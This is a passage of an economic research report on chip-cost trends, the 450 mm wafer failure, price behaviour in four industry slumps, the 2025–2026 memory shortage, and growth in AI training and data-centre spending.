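| 70 nm (Intel's 65 nm) | 2010 | 2006 | 4 |

This is some evidence against Kelly's view. Silicon's properties were the same in 1998 as in 1990, but the interval between nodes fell by a third. The industry evidently could have moved faster than its three-year pace, which was at least partly a habit.

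The roadmaps' contribution is harder to measure. Korean and Taiwanese companies were becoming serious competitors at the time, which would have pushed everyone to move faster. Intel also had its own reason to speed up. It had stopped making memory chips in 1985 and let its manufacturing fall behind, and by 1991 it was adopting new nodes three years after the memory makers. It moved to a two-year cycle to close the gap, caught up in 1997, and then kept the faster pace. Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the effect of coordinating the research from the effect of announcing a faster target that suppliers believed.

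The acceleration also doesn't quite fit the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a belief in three-year nodes should have produced three-year nodes. In Moore's telling, companies recognised the three-year pattern and all tried to get slightly ahead of it, which shortened the cycle. Later attempts to slow down failed for the same reason. The planners of the 1999 roadmap scheduled a return to a longer cycle, but the 130 nm node arrived two years after the 180 nm one. Some in the industry repeatedly asked for a slower pace to improve profits, but nobody acted on it. Fear of competitors seems to have determined the pace more than the roadmap did.

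### The failure of 450 mm wafers

Chipmakers periodically moved to larger wafers to hold down the cost of silicon. They adopted wafers 300 mm across around 2002. In 2005, Intel expected to use 450 mm wafers by the 22 nm node. In May 2008, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC announced that they had agreed to move to 450 mm together. Bob Bruck, a vice president in Intel's manufacturing group, predicted that the move would follow the pattern of earlier transitions.

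Five chipmakers and New York State backed the commitment by supporting a consortium to develop the equipment. In a briefing for suppliers, G450C (2013) reported good progress on wafer quality and said more than 25 tools were due for delivery that year. According to *Is 450mm Dead In The Water?* (LaPedus, 2014), the largest chipmakers wanted pilot lines by 2016 and full production by 2018.

Instead, Intel pulled back from 450 mm wafers in 2014, reportedly because its factories were underused and the shell of a planned new one stood empty, according to SemiWiki. TSMC withdrew two years later. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) found that the consortium had quietly wound down. By then, Intel had been making 22 nm chips on 300 mm wafers for years.

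The reports describe no physical obstacle, but the economics were poor. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, and supporters of the larger size promised a 30% cut in cost. A blog post from the design-software company Cadence cites a factory cost model that put the saving at 20% to 25%. This one-time saving equals about one year of the cost decline under three-year nodes. Toolmakers had already paid for the move to 300 mm, and they would have had to redesign their machines again for the few chipmakers able to afford a 450 mm factory. They also had reason to fear selling fewer machines if each one processed more silicon.

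Like the roadmaps, the plan had a public target, a consortium and the support of the most powerful companies in the industry. But a chipmaker that missed a node had to sell slower or more expensive products than its rivals, while one that stayed with 300 mm wafers lost nothing unless somebody else paid for the new equipment first. Shared expectations seem to produce a trend only when each company is better off acting on them, and Intel's backing could not make up for its suppliers' weak incentives. This is evidence against giving Intel too much credit for the earlier success.

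The cost of silicon duly rose. Intel published its own version of Flamm's identity in 2015, with every quantity set to 1 at the 130 nm node. Flamm read these values from the chart, so the products are only approximate:

| Node | Year | Cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
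| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Cost per transistor fell about 17% a year, compared with the 29% expected from a new node every two years. Expensive silicon was one reason. Another was that, down to 22 nm, the area of a transistor shrank by 38% at each node rather than 50%, mainly because the wiring between transistors had become more complex. Flamm finds the identical 38% at five successive nodes suspicious, and thinks Intel may have plotted a trend rather than measurements.

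### The end of the two-year cadence

Intel began selling 14 nm chips in 2014. According to Flamm's 2020 paper, it did not expect its 10 nm processors before late 2019, about five years later. Intel's 2016 annual report acknowledged the end of "tick-tock", the company's name for its two-year manufacturing cycle.

Intel had strong reasons to continue the two-year cycle. It had used the cycle in its marketing since 2007 and had dominated the industry by being first. The difficulty was printing the patterns. Chipmakers were using light with a wavelength of 193 nm to draw much smaller features. They had hoped to have machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which has a far shorter wavelength, as early as 2004, but the machines were many years late. In the meantime, chipmakers had to pattern the finest layers in two or more passes, which took longer and cost more.

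Mack estimates that the cost per area of finished silicon rose about 10% a year in the decade to 2015, while the area per transistor fell about 25% a year. The cost per transistor therefore fell about 17% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If the area per transistor had shrunk by only 9% a year, the cost per transistor would have stayed about the same.

Some companies reported that this had already happened. Samsung's head of marketing for contract manufacturing said that transistors cost more at 14 nm than before. Nvidia and AMD, which design graphics chips and pay others to make them, skipped the 20 nm generation and stayed at 28 nm for five years. But Intel's figures show costs falling faster than ever at 14 nm. Flamm examined both sets of claims and concluded that cost declines had slowed greatly. The decline in memory-chip prices also slowed, from 29% a year between 2005 and 2011 to 14% a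 year between 2011 and 2016, according to the Bank of Japan's index converted to dollars.

Physics was not the only cause of the five-year delay. In 2017 TSMC was reportedly already making chips for Apple on a process it called 10 nm, which suggests that some of the delay was Intel's own failure, although industry observers considered TSMC's process only about half a step beyond Intel's 14 nm. Companies were also coordinating less. Intel and others had reportedly left the international roadmap around 2012, and it ended in 2015. Perhaps companies stopped planning together because they could see that the next steps would not be profitable.

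LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire noted in *What Happened To 450mm?* that it was still technically possible to shrink transistors further in 2014, but without the same economic benefits. As features approached atomic dimensions, each node needed more expensive equipment, took longer to develop and saved less. Fear of falling behind rivals no longer kept every company on schedule, because some could do better by skipping a node.

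### The price of keeping the trend going

The cost of a transistor fell for decades partly because chipmakers spent ever more on factories. Kyu describes a rule of thumb called Rock's law: the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or grows about 19% a year. Spencer and Seidel put the industry's long-run sales growth at a little over 15% a year. Moore warned in 2006 that capital costs were rising faster than revenue, and by 2015 a leading factory cost $14 billion. When factory costs grow faster than the industry's revenue, fewer companies can afford to build a factory, which was a major reason 450 mm wafers failed.

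Design has become more expensive too. Flamm cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014, an increase of about 25% a year. Such costs matter little to a company selling hundreds of millions of phones, but they can outweigh any saving from cheaper transistors when a product has small sales.

Research effort has grown in a similar way. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, which means the number needed had doubled roughly every ten years. If the same work could simply be spread over more time, a research force of the original size would need about 36 years to achieve a doubling that took the larger one two years. The calculation is crude, since some research cannot be spread out like this, but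 it shows how much a steady cost trend can depend on growing budgets.

Those budgets grew faster than the economy for a long time. Semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09% of American GDP in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997, according to Flamm's 2004 paper, which means its share grew by about 7% a year. A sector that small can keep gaining share for decades, but at the same rate it would have passed 10% of GDP in the mid-2030s. The falling cost of a transistor therefore depended on spending growth that also had limits, although it was much slower than the growth of AI training budgets.

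### AI chips

AI chips are a recent test of whether computation can keep getting cheaper without a regular supply of cheaper transistors. Epoch AI's figure of 49% more performance per dollar each year means the cost of computation falls 33% a year. That is slightly faster than the 29% a year from two-year nodes, but much less regular, since most of the gain came after mid-2024 with the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

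The figure is the average performance per dollar of all the chips sold in a quarter, weighted by spending. While buyers keep choosing the same model, it changes only with prices. When a better model appears, the average rises as that model's share of spending grows. For example, if a new chip offers 2.25 times the performance per dollar of the old one and takes 80% of spending, the average doubles (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 2). Once nearly all buyers have switched, switching can add little more to the average until the next generation arrives.

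The Blackwell gain came mainly from Nvidia putting more silicon into each product and improving the design, without raising the price in proportion. Each chip joins two large pieces of silicon in a single package. Smaller transistors can explain little of the gain, because TSMC makes these chips on a refined version of the process it used for Nvidia's previous generation. Less precise number formats also explain little, because Epoch AI's measure largely cancels their effect. Adding silicon resembles the early years of Moore's law, when chipmakers mainly added components, and Mack observed in 2015 that the largest graphics processors were still improving in that way. This approach suits AI because its calculations divide easily among many processors, unlike those of much ordinary software.

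Adding silicon raises performance, but it makes computation cheaper only if the price rises by less. That price depends partly on the seller's profit margin. Flamm explains that a fall in production cost passes fully into prices under perfect competition, but the effect on prices can be smaller or larger when a few companies control a market. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so Epoch AI's series reflects Nvidia's pricing as well as its engineering. If competitors force Nvidia to accept lower margins, performance per dollar could rise quickly for a few years with no improvement in manufacturing, but those gains would end once margins could fall no further.

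## What happened to unit costs when investors lost money

Sellers' margins affect prices most after an industry has built far too much capacity or far too little, so prices then move for reasons unrelated to engineering. Most of the long records are of prices rather than costs, which makes it hard to test the common worry that costs will stop falling once investors stop paying for new factories.

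### Prices above and below cost

Suppose a factory makes a chip for $1.00, with 60 cents going to buildings and machines and 40 cents to materials, power and wages. If a glut pushes the price down to 50 cents, the owner loses money on every chip but would lose more by closing, because the owner has already paid for the buildings and machines. The factory keeps running, and the price has halved with no change in cost. Nobody would build another such factory at that price, so the price should drift back towards $1.00 as demand grows, unless engineers have cut the cost in the meantime. In a shortage, the price can stay well above $1.00 until companies build new capacity.

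Chipmakers have another reason to sell below cost. The share of working chips rises as a factory gains experience with a design, so a company may accept losses now to make more chips and lower its later costs.

These effects were large in the 1990s. According to Flamm's 2004 paper, quality-adjusted prices for DRAM, the working memory of most computers, fell only 12% a year from mid-1991 to late 1995, when people were buying personal computers in record numbers. Over the next three years they fell 64% a year. Flamm's cost model gives a long-run fall of about 30% a year if a new manufacturing node arrives every three years, and 41% if one arrives every two.

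If costs fell at the slower rate during the boom and at the faster rate afterward, the ratio of price to cost nearly tripled by late 1995, then dropped to about 0.6 of its 1991 level by late 1998. Over the whole seven and a half years, the price fell 38% a year, within the range Flamm's cost model gives. A trend fitted only to the last three years would have been far too steep, and Flamm warned at the time that prices could not keep falling by over 60% a year.

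### Four slumps side by side

The table compares four slumps, and its last three columns give the yearly fall in unit price. Internet transit, which providers sell by capacity per month, is the service of carrying a network's traffic to the rest of the internet.

| Slump | Investment | Output | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, 1985 | About 30% of Japanese makers' sales in 1984, then cut | Bits sold kept rising | 43% (1980–85) | 25% (1985–90) | 17% (1990–95) |
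| Processors, 2001 | Cut as world chip revenue fell by about a third | PC shipments dipped about 4% | 50% (1995–99) | 49% (1999–2004) | 38% (2005–07) |
| Solar modules, 2011–13 | Factory equipment spending fell by more than three quarters | New capacity rose from about 30 to 38 gigawatts a year | About 0% (2004–08) | About 27% (2008–13) | 11–12% (2013–23) |
| Internet transit, 2001 | US telecom capital spending roughly halved | Traffic roughly doubled each year | 25% (1998–2000) | 44% (2000–03) | 25% (2003–06) |

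The chip prices come from Flamm's 2020 paper. The solar and transit rows use rounder figures, and nobody has adjusted the transit prices for quality.

### Memory chips after 1985

American chipmakers' backlog of orders nearly tripled between the end of 1982 and early 1984. Companies built new factories to meet the demand, but then computer sales weakened. The price of a 256-kilobit memory chip fell from close to $20 in 1984 to $3.50 in 1985, and sometimes to $2 soon afterwards. Almost every large chipmaker lost money in 1985.

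That collapse exaggerates the change in the trend, since any new generation of memory chip gets much cheaper in its first years. The 43% in the table is a better measure of the pace before the slump because it comes from an index that covers several generations.

American companies suffered most. The share of the US DRAM market held by those that made chips for sale to others fell from 100% in 1975 to 5% in 1986, according to the Cato Institute. The American industry accused Japanese companies of selling below cost, and in 1986 the two governments signed a trade agreement. Under the agreement, Flamm (1993) reports in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, Japan's trade ministry required a licence for each export sale and approved only prices above a set minimum. Because Japanese companies made 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM by then, this in effect put a floor under the world price.

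Memory prices rose in 1987 and 1988 after falling for about twenty years. Large American buyers with contracts paid about 60% more for 256K chips by early 1988 than a year earlier, and retail prices for immediate delivery quadrupled. In Flamm's sample of contracts, mostly from European buyers, the price of 256K chips more than doubled between early 1986 and early 1989.

Manufacturing costs can't explain the steep price rises, because the same chips soon cost less inside Japan, where the price floor did not apply, than abroad. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* also attributes the rises to the agreement's rules against dumping. Computer makers complained so much that the US government dropped those rules in 1991. But demand was recovering too, and Flamm says only that the agreement may have set off the reversal.

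Memory prices took much longer to return to their earlier rate of decline than the price floor can easily explain. They fell 45% a year from 1974 to 1985, but only about 30% a year from 1985 to 1999. The decline was 17% a year in the first half of the 1990s and 46% a year in the second half. By the end of 1999, prices were nearly 30 times higher than they would have been if the 1974–1985 rate had continued.

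The slump may not have caused the slowdown, because the earlier pace may have been unusually fast. Flamm's 2004 paper suggests that Japanese companies were making large one-time improvements in manufacturing around 1980, partly through research that their government helped to fund. Processor prices also fell more slowly, by 27% a year in 1985–94 compared with 38% in 1975–85, although the memory price floor did not cover processors. Flamm's cost model gives the later 30% annual decline when a new manufacturing node arrives every three years. The slump, the trade dispute and the end of a period of rapid catching up all came at about the same time, so the price series cannot separate their effects.

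### Memory and processors after 2001

The 2001 slump cut chip revenue much more deeply but affected prices less. Processor prices fell at almost exactly the same rate in the five years before and after it. The decline slowed later, to 38% a year between 2005 and 2007 and 11% a year from 2007 to 2011. That timing fits the end of Dennard scaling, when clock frequencies stopped rising around 2004, better than it fits the crash. The processor figures are official US statistics, and the statistics bureau never fully published its methods, but an index that Flamm built from Intel's price lists follows a similar pattern.

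Memory prices fell between 24% and 32% a year from about 2000 to early 2005, depending on the index. That was close to the long-run rate but slower than in the late 1990s, when a glut pushed prices down faster than costs.

Companies had also committed to the next improvements before the money ran out. The 130 nm node and 300 mm wafers still arrived in 2001 and 2002, and the slump delayed Intel's next node by less than a year, if at all.

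### Solar modules from 2008 to 2013

Around 2008, subsidies in Germany and Spain created more demand for solar panels than the supply of purified silicon could meet. Silicon for immediate delivery rose above $400 a kilogram, and modules stayed at roughly $4 per watt for several years even as production grew quickly. Manufacturers, many of them Chinese companies with loans from state banks, then built far more capacity than buyers needed. By the end of 2012, silicon cost less than $20 a kilogram.

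Q-Cells, a German company that had been the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008, filed for insolvency in April 2012. The main subsidiary of China's Suntech, which had recently been the largest maker of modules, went bankrupt in March 2013. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a module cost $0.82 per watt by that year.

Wright's law gives a rough estimate of how much of this price drop came from lower costs. The world's installed solar capacity grew from about 16 gigawatts at the end of 2008 to about 139 at the end of 2013, just over three doublings. With the exponent Lafond and colleagues measured for solar, −0.380, module prices should have fallen 56%, to about $1.75. The actual price was less than half of that. Some of the difference came from the end of the silicon shortage, which had held the 2008 price above the trend, and some came from manufacturers selling at a loss.

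The price stopped falling for a year or two after 2013, then fell again. Baumgärtner and Farmer's figure for 2023, $0.26 in 2020 dollars, implies a fall of 11% to 12% a year over the decade after the bankruptcies, slightly faster than the 10% a year that Farmer and Lafond found for the previous 33 years. Costs had evidently fallen to the distressed prices of 2013, since one would expect a price far below cost to recover or at least stop falling. The failure of the largest companies did not slow the trend over the decade as a whole.

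### Internet transit after 2001

The most widely used record of internet capacity prices comes from the consultant William Norton, who asked network operators what they paid. One megabit per second of transit cost about $1,200 a month in 1998 and $675 in 2000. After telecom companies began to fail, the price fell faster, to $120 in 2003. The decline then slowed, with the price at $50 in 2006, but sped up again and brought the price to about $5 in 2010. The price fell by an average of 37% a year over the twelve years.

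The fast fall after 2000 resembles the factory selling at 50 cents. The cable was already in the ground, carrying more traffic cost its owners little, and the companies that bought networks out of bankruptcy did not have to earn back what the builders had spent. But idle cable cannot explain why the falls continued for a decade while traffic doubled repeatedly. Equipment makers kept increasing how much data one fibre could carry, so owners could expand capacity by replacing the electronics at each end without digging up the cable.

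Norton's figures are the weakest evidence among the four cases. Prices differed a lot between cities and between small and large customers, and the survey recorded what buyers reported paying, not sellers' costs.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

A boom has instead raised memory prices. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The average for all DRAM reached $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, after years when 20 to 30 cents was normal. Starting from 25 cents, that increase cancels nearly six years of 30% annual price declines. The previous peak, in 2018, was about $1 per gigabit for server memory.

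The same has happened with flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that revenue rose about 400% in a year while bits shipped rose 14%. Each bit therefore cost about 4.4 times as much, and by the logarithm rule, price accounts for 92% of revenue growth.

There is little sign that memory became harder to make. Shipments were still growing, and Samsung reported a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, about $80 billion, for the third quarter. Buyers were competing for a supply that nobody could expand quickly. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese article on findings by the research firm Counterpoint, reports that most of the major new factories will start production in 2028. Memory makers had also cut investment heavily during a slump in 2023, which probably made the shortage worse.

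AI is the main source of the extra demand for memory, which now extends well beyond the specialised memory attached to AI chips. AI systems that carry out long tasks also need many ordinary processors, each with its own memory. Counterpoint found that cloud companies used to install four AI chips for every ordinary processor and now install two. Other customers have stopped buying. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that price increases had begun to weaken consumer demand, while suppliers were planning to raise the prices of server memory and storage by more than 30% in one quarter. Phone and PC shipments later fell about 20%.

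This matters for any estimate of AI compute based on spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) forecast that memory would account for 47% of the large cloud providers' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total expenditure growing by 50% in 2027. On those figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. TrendForce has since raised its growth forecast to 60%, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports, but with the same memory share, other spending would still fall slightly. A forecaster who looked only at total spending would expect a large increase in computing capacity, when much of the extra money would go to memory makers' profits.

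A rise in memory prices can greatly reduce performance per dollar even if AI chips keep improving. Suppose memory makes up a quarter of the cost of a server and its price rises fivefold. The server then costs twice as much. If its processors also do 49% more work, Epoch AI's yearly rate of improvement for chips, a dollar still buys about 25% less computation than before. The cost shares here are invented. Epoch AI's series would miss most of such a change because it ends in 2025 and leaves out the cost of servers.

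DRAM prices are rising more slowly now. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts that compound to a rise of 8% to 31% over 2027. Counterpoint expects prices to level off around the middle of the year.

Neither firm forecasts a fall, and many buyers have signed multi-year contracts. Price caps in such contracts apply to nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Counterpoint expects the contracts to support prices, but they may not do so in a glut. Flamm found that memory contracts in the 1980s served mainly to guarantee quantities, and that buyers got the price lowered whenever the market fell, even if the contract did not allow for it.

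If the new factories all open around 2028 and demand has weakened by then, memory prices could fall much faster than costs. Measuring from the peak of the shortage to the bottom of the glut would then greatly overstate progress, because most of the price drop would come from shrinking margins.

### Why falling costs can outlast the investors

Bankruptcy changes a factory's owner but usually leaves the factory standing. The American company Micron bought DRAM plants from Japanese makers that were leaving the business, and the South Korean group Hanwha bought Q-Cells. If a rival buys the factory in the earlier example for a third of what it cost to build, the capital cost per chip falls from 60 cents to 20 cents, and the new owner can profit at any price above 60 cents. Customers benefit at the previous investors' expense, but the reduction happens only once, because the next factory will cost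 the full amount to build.

Knowledge is more durable, because engineers move to other companies, suppliers sell improved machines to the surviving companies, and published methods remain available. Research also takes years, so a project that began in the boom can produce results in the slump, as happened with the 130 nm node. For the same reason, cuts in research would affect costs only several years later, when people may no longer connect the effect with the crash.

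Under Wright's law, the trend could slow if production fell, because less production means less learning. In these four cases, however, output fell very little or kept growing. Tezzaron's *DRAM Pricing* reports that the memory market is erratic in dollars but grows every year in bits. Falling prices explain the difference. If chip revenue drops by a third and prices drop by 30%, buyers still get about 95% as many transistors or bits as in the year before.

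AI chips could be a more severe test because production has been growing so quickly. The computing power of newly sold chips has risen 2.5-fold a year, so all the chips ever sold amount to only about 1.7 years of current output. If buyers halved their spending for a year while performance per dollar still rose 49%, they would get 75% as much new computing power as the year before. The cumulative total would grow 45% that year instead of the usual 150%, which is about 40% of the usual learning, measured in doublings. If experience and time contribute equally to lowering costs, as they seem to have done in wartime production, costs would fall at about 70% of their normal rate that year.

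Companies also cancel factories in a slump. This usually causes a shortage some years later, which raises prices for a while but doesn't change what engineers know how to do.

Consolidation may have longer effects. The DRAM industry lost Japanese, Taiwanese and European producers one after another. Qimonda, the last European producer, filed for bankruptcy in early 2009, and by 2011 Samsung, Hynix and Micron had between 80% and 90% of world sales. Memory prices fell 27% to 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, but over the next five years the Korean price indexes, which cover most of the world's DRAM, hardly fell.

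Both a lack of competition and technical limits could explain the slowdown. Micron told its investors in the same years that further shrinking had become difficult, and Flamm treats the slowdown as evidence about technology. A concentrated industry also has less reason to build spare capacity, and the same three companies took 88% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. New competitors can undo some of the effects of concentration, as the Korean companies did when they entered the market in the mid-1980s. China's YMTC already ships 16% of the world's flash memory by bits, up almost four percentage points in a year.

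### No effect, a delay or a lower rate

The solar and transit records are most consistent with no lasting effect. Prices fell unusually fast during the glut, slowed for a few years as margins recovered, and then resumed falling at roughly the old pace. Processors after 2001 show no effect from the slump, and their later slowdown came from physical limits. Memory prices fell more slowly for about ten years after 1985, but the trade agreement and the unusually fast decline before 1985 make it impossible to tell how much of that slowdown the slump caused. All four cases are compatible with a short delay, since price records this noisy would hide a loss of six months or a year.

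Four cases are a small sample, and they are less independent than they look. Two come from the chip industry, and the slumps in processors and transit were parts of the same crash. Buyers of all four products wanted much more as soon as the price fell, and governments supported at least the chip and solar industries through their worst years. The cases are also famous because the technologies succeeded, so they have the same selection bias as the 53-technology sample.

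The evidence supports extending a unit-cost trend through a crash, with a wider margin of error and some allowance for slower learning if output falls. The starting point of the measurement matters more. Measuring the rate from one boom to the next, or averaging it over a full cycle, removes most of the effect of changing profit margins. The 2026 memory price is a poor starting point for a cost forecast, as was the 2013 price of a solar module until later costs confirmed it.

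## How fast AI spending has grown, 2016 to 2026

A forecast of AI computing power needs figures for both spending and prices, but people use "AI spending" for at least three different sums. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released and nearly $7 billion on computing in total. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had combined capital expenditure of $226 billion that year, a total Wachter and Wachter (2026) compiled from company accounts in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

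These sums overlap, so adding them together would count some machines twice. Microsoft buys a server, which is capital expenditure. OpenAI rents the server, and the rent is part of its yearly compute bill. If OpenAI uses some of the rented hours to train a model, they are also part of the cost of a training run. The three sums have grown at very different rates:

| | Recent figure | Growth per year | Main evidence |
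|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $500 million (xAI's Grok 4, 2025) | 2.4× since 2016, 3.5× since 2020 | Outside estimates of chips, hours and prices |
| A laboratory's compute bill | Nearly $40 billion (Anthropic, annual rate in late 2026) | 3× to 4× since 2023 | Press reports of company documents |
| Capital expenditure of five hyperscalers | $755 billion (2026 forecast) | 1.7× since 2023 | Company accounts and forecasts |

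### The cost of one training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten most compute-intensive models at its release. Their preferred measure is amortised cost, which counts the value the machines lose during the run.

Suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 (an invented price). The researchers multiply this by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include networking, which gives about $20,200. If training starts a year after the chip went on sale, the equipment is worth 72% of that, or about $14,500. It then loses value at about 32% a year, or 53 cents an hour. At that rate, a 90-day run on 10,000 such chips takes 21.6 million chip-hours and costs about $11.5 million.

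The researchers add the cost of electricity, which they calculate from each chip's rated power, its typical utilization, the overhead for cooling and the local electricity price. On average, AI chips make up 44% of the total, other server components 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%.

A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. It gives almost the same growth rate, but its cost estimates are about twice as high, probably because large developers own their machines or negotiate lower rents.

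Neither method includes the cost of staff or of experiments before the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated both costs for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. They assumed that a model's total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. For staff, they counted the contributors named on each model's research paper, guessed how much of their time each had given, and multiplied by typical pay. GPT-4's 284 contributors cost about $19 million for each year of work, using the middle values of 20% of a person's time and $330,000 in yearly pay. Staff costs, including shares given to employees, made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models.

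Google's models are the weakest part of the data. Google trained them on its own chips, called TPUs, which it did not sell at the time, so they had no purchase price. For one generation, the researchers used a value between a low estimate of $2,203 per chip, based on manufacturing costs, and a high estimate of $12,119, based on the price of comparable chips. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate from 2.4× to about 3× a year, above the original 90% range of 2.0× to 2.9×. The estimates also omit the costs of the data-centre building and of acquiring training data.

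### Why 2.4× became 3.5×

Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that spending had grown 2.4× a year, while Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5×. The difference appears to come mainly from the starting date. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes both rates to Epoch AI and gives the lower rate for 2016 onward and the higher rate for 2020 onward.

We can test this explanation with the list of costs for 59 models that Epoch AI still publishes under the 2.4× headline. The rates below come from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those costs over different periods.

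| Models in the fit | Number | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2023 | 51 | 2.4× |
| 2016 to July 2025 | 59 | 2.7× |
| 2016 to 2019 | 21 | 1.8× |
| 2020 to July 2025 | 38 | 4.6× |
| 2020 to July 2025, language models only | 33 | 4.0× |

Ending the data in 2023, as Cottier and colleagues did, reproduces their growth rate of 2.4× a year. Costs rose much faster after 2020 than before, so a later starting date gives a steeper line. The slope also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Comparing only GPT-3, at $2 million in May 2020, with Grok 4, at $500 million in July 2025, gives 2.9× a year. Epoch AI's 3.5× falls between that and the fitted rates, and a range of 3× to 4.5× describes the period since 2020 better than any single number.

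The most recent data are also thin. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database, and by July 2026 the record was only about ten times GPT-4's cost of $40 million. Growth of 3.5× a year from GPT-4 would have brought the record to about $2.6 billion by then, and even 2.4× a year would have brought it to about $740 million. Growth may have slowed, but missing estimates could explain the gap just as well. Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025, and without a compute estimate there is usually no cost estimate.

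Statements by company leaders are a poor substitute. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's final training runs in roughly that period is half as much.

### A laboratory's yearly compute bill

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, so their compute spending goes mainly to cloud companies. It covers final training runs, experiments, and answering users' requests (inference).

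OpenAI's bill for 2024 shows how Epoch AI makes these estimates. Press reports put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research at $1 billion, but the research figure was only that year's share of an expense spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research $2 billion and the total $6.8 billion. Three years would make the total $7.8 billion. The reported numbers came from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They are at least consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and its large losses.

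Epoch AI had to make further guesses to estimate how much of this went to final training runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of that period, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these gives a cost of $130 million if all three values are low and $1.2 billion if all three are high. Neither extreme is likely, so the real uncertainty is smaller, but the share of research and training spending that Epoch AI assigns to final runs, 10%, could still easily be 5% or 20%.

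OpenAI's spending rose to about $16 billion in 2025. According to the news summary *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*, its president, Greg Brockman, testified in court in 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion that year, up from $30 million in 2017. That would be growth of 2.3× a year over nine years. From 2024 to 2026 the rate was about 2.7× a year, and in November 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's current rate at 3×.

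Anthropic's bill has grown faster from a smaller start. By the same estimates, it was $433 million for the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. That quarter annualises to close to $40 billion, which implies growth of about 4× a year. The actual bill for 2026 will be lower, because Anthropic paid only about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $29 billion, or 67 times the 2023 figure, which is still growth of about 4× a year.

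Much of this evidence started as companies' own projections. For Anthropic's spending in 2025, for example, Epoch AI relied on press reports of a forecast that the company had labelled "optimistic". OpenAI's spending can be partly checked against the electrical capacity it disclosed for the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. That capacity roughly tripled each year, much like the reported spending.

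The bills also leave out some computing. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and run them on their own machines, and including this would add roughly a quarter to the computing behind those models. But a bigger bill also partly reflects higher prices. Chip rents rose about 30% in early 2026. If a laboratory's bill triples while rents rise 30%, it gets only 2.3 times as many hours on the same kind of chip.

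### Hyperscalers' capital expenditure

The hyperscalers are listed companies that must report their capital expenditure, so their past totals are much more reliable than the estimates for laboratories or training runs. The totals here come from Wachter and Wachter, and the changes are calculated from them.

| Year | Five-firm total | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | |
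| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | +98% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | +44% |

As with training runs, the average growth rate depends on the starting year. Average annual growth to the 2026 forecast is 49% from 2022, 71% from 2023 and 83% from 2024. Spending was flat before the boom, so the average from 2022 combines the flat period with the boom.

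The 98% growth figure for 2026 is probably too high, because the 2025 figures for Microsoft and Oracle cover financial years that ended in June and May. If the forecast for Microsoft is for calendar year 2026, the increase from $65 billion to $175 billion covers eighteen months of growth. The combined spending of the three companies that report by calendar year (Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) was forecast to grow 75%, from $295 billion to $515 billion.

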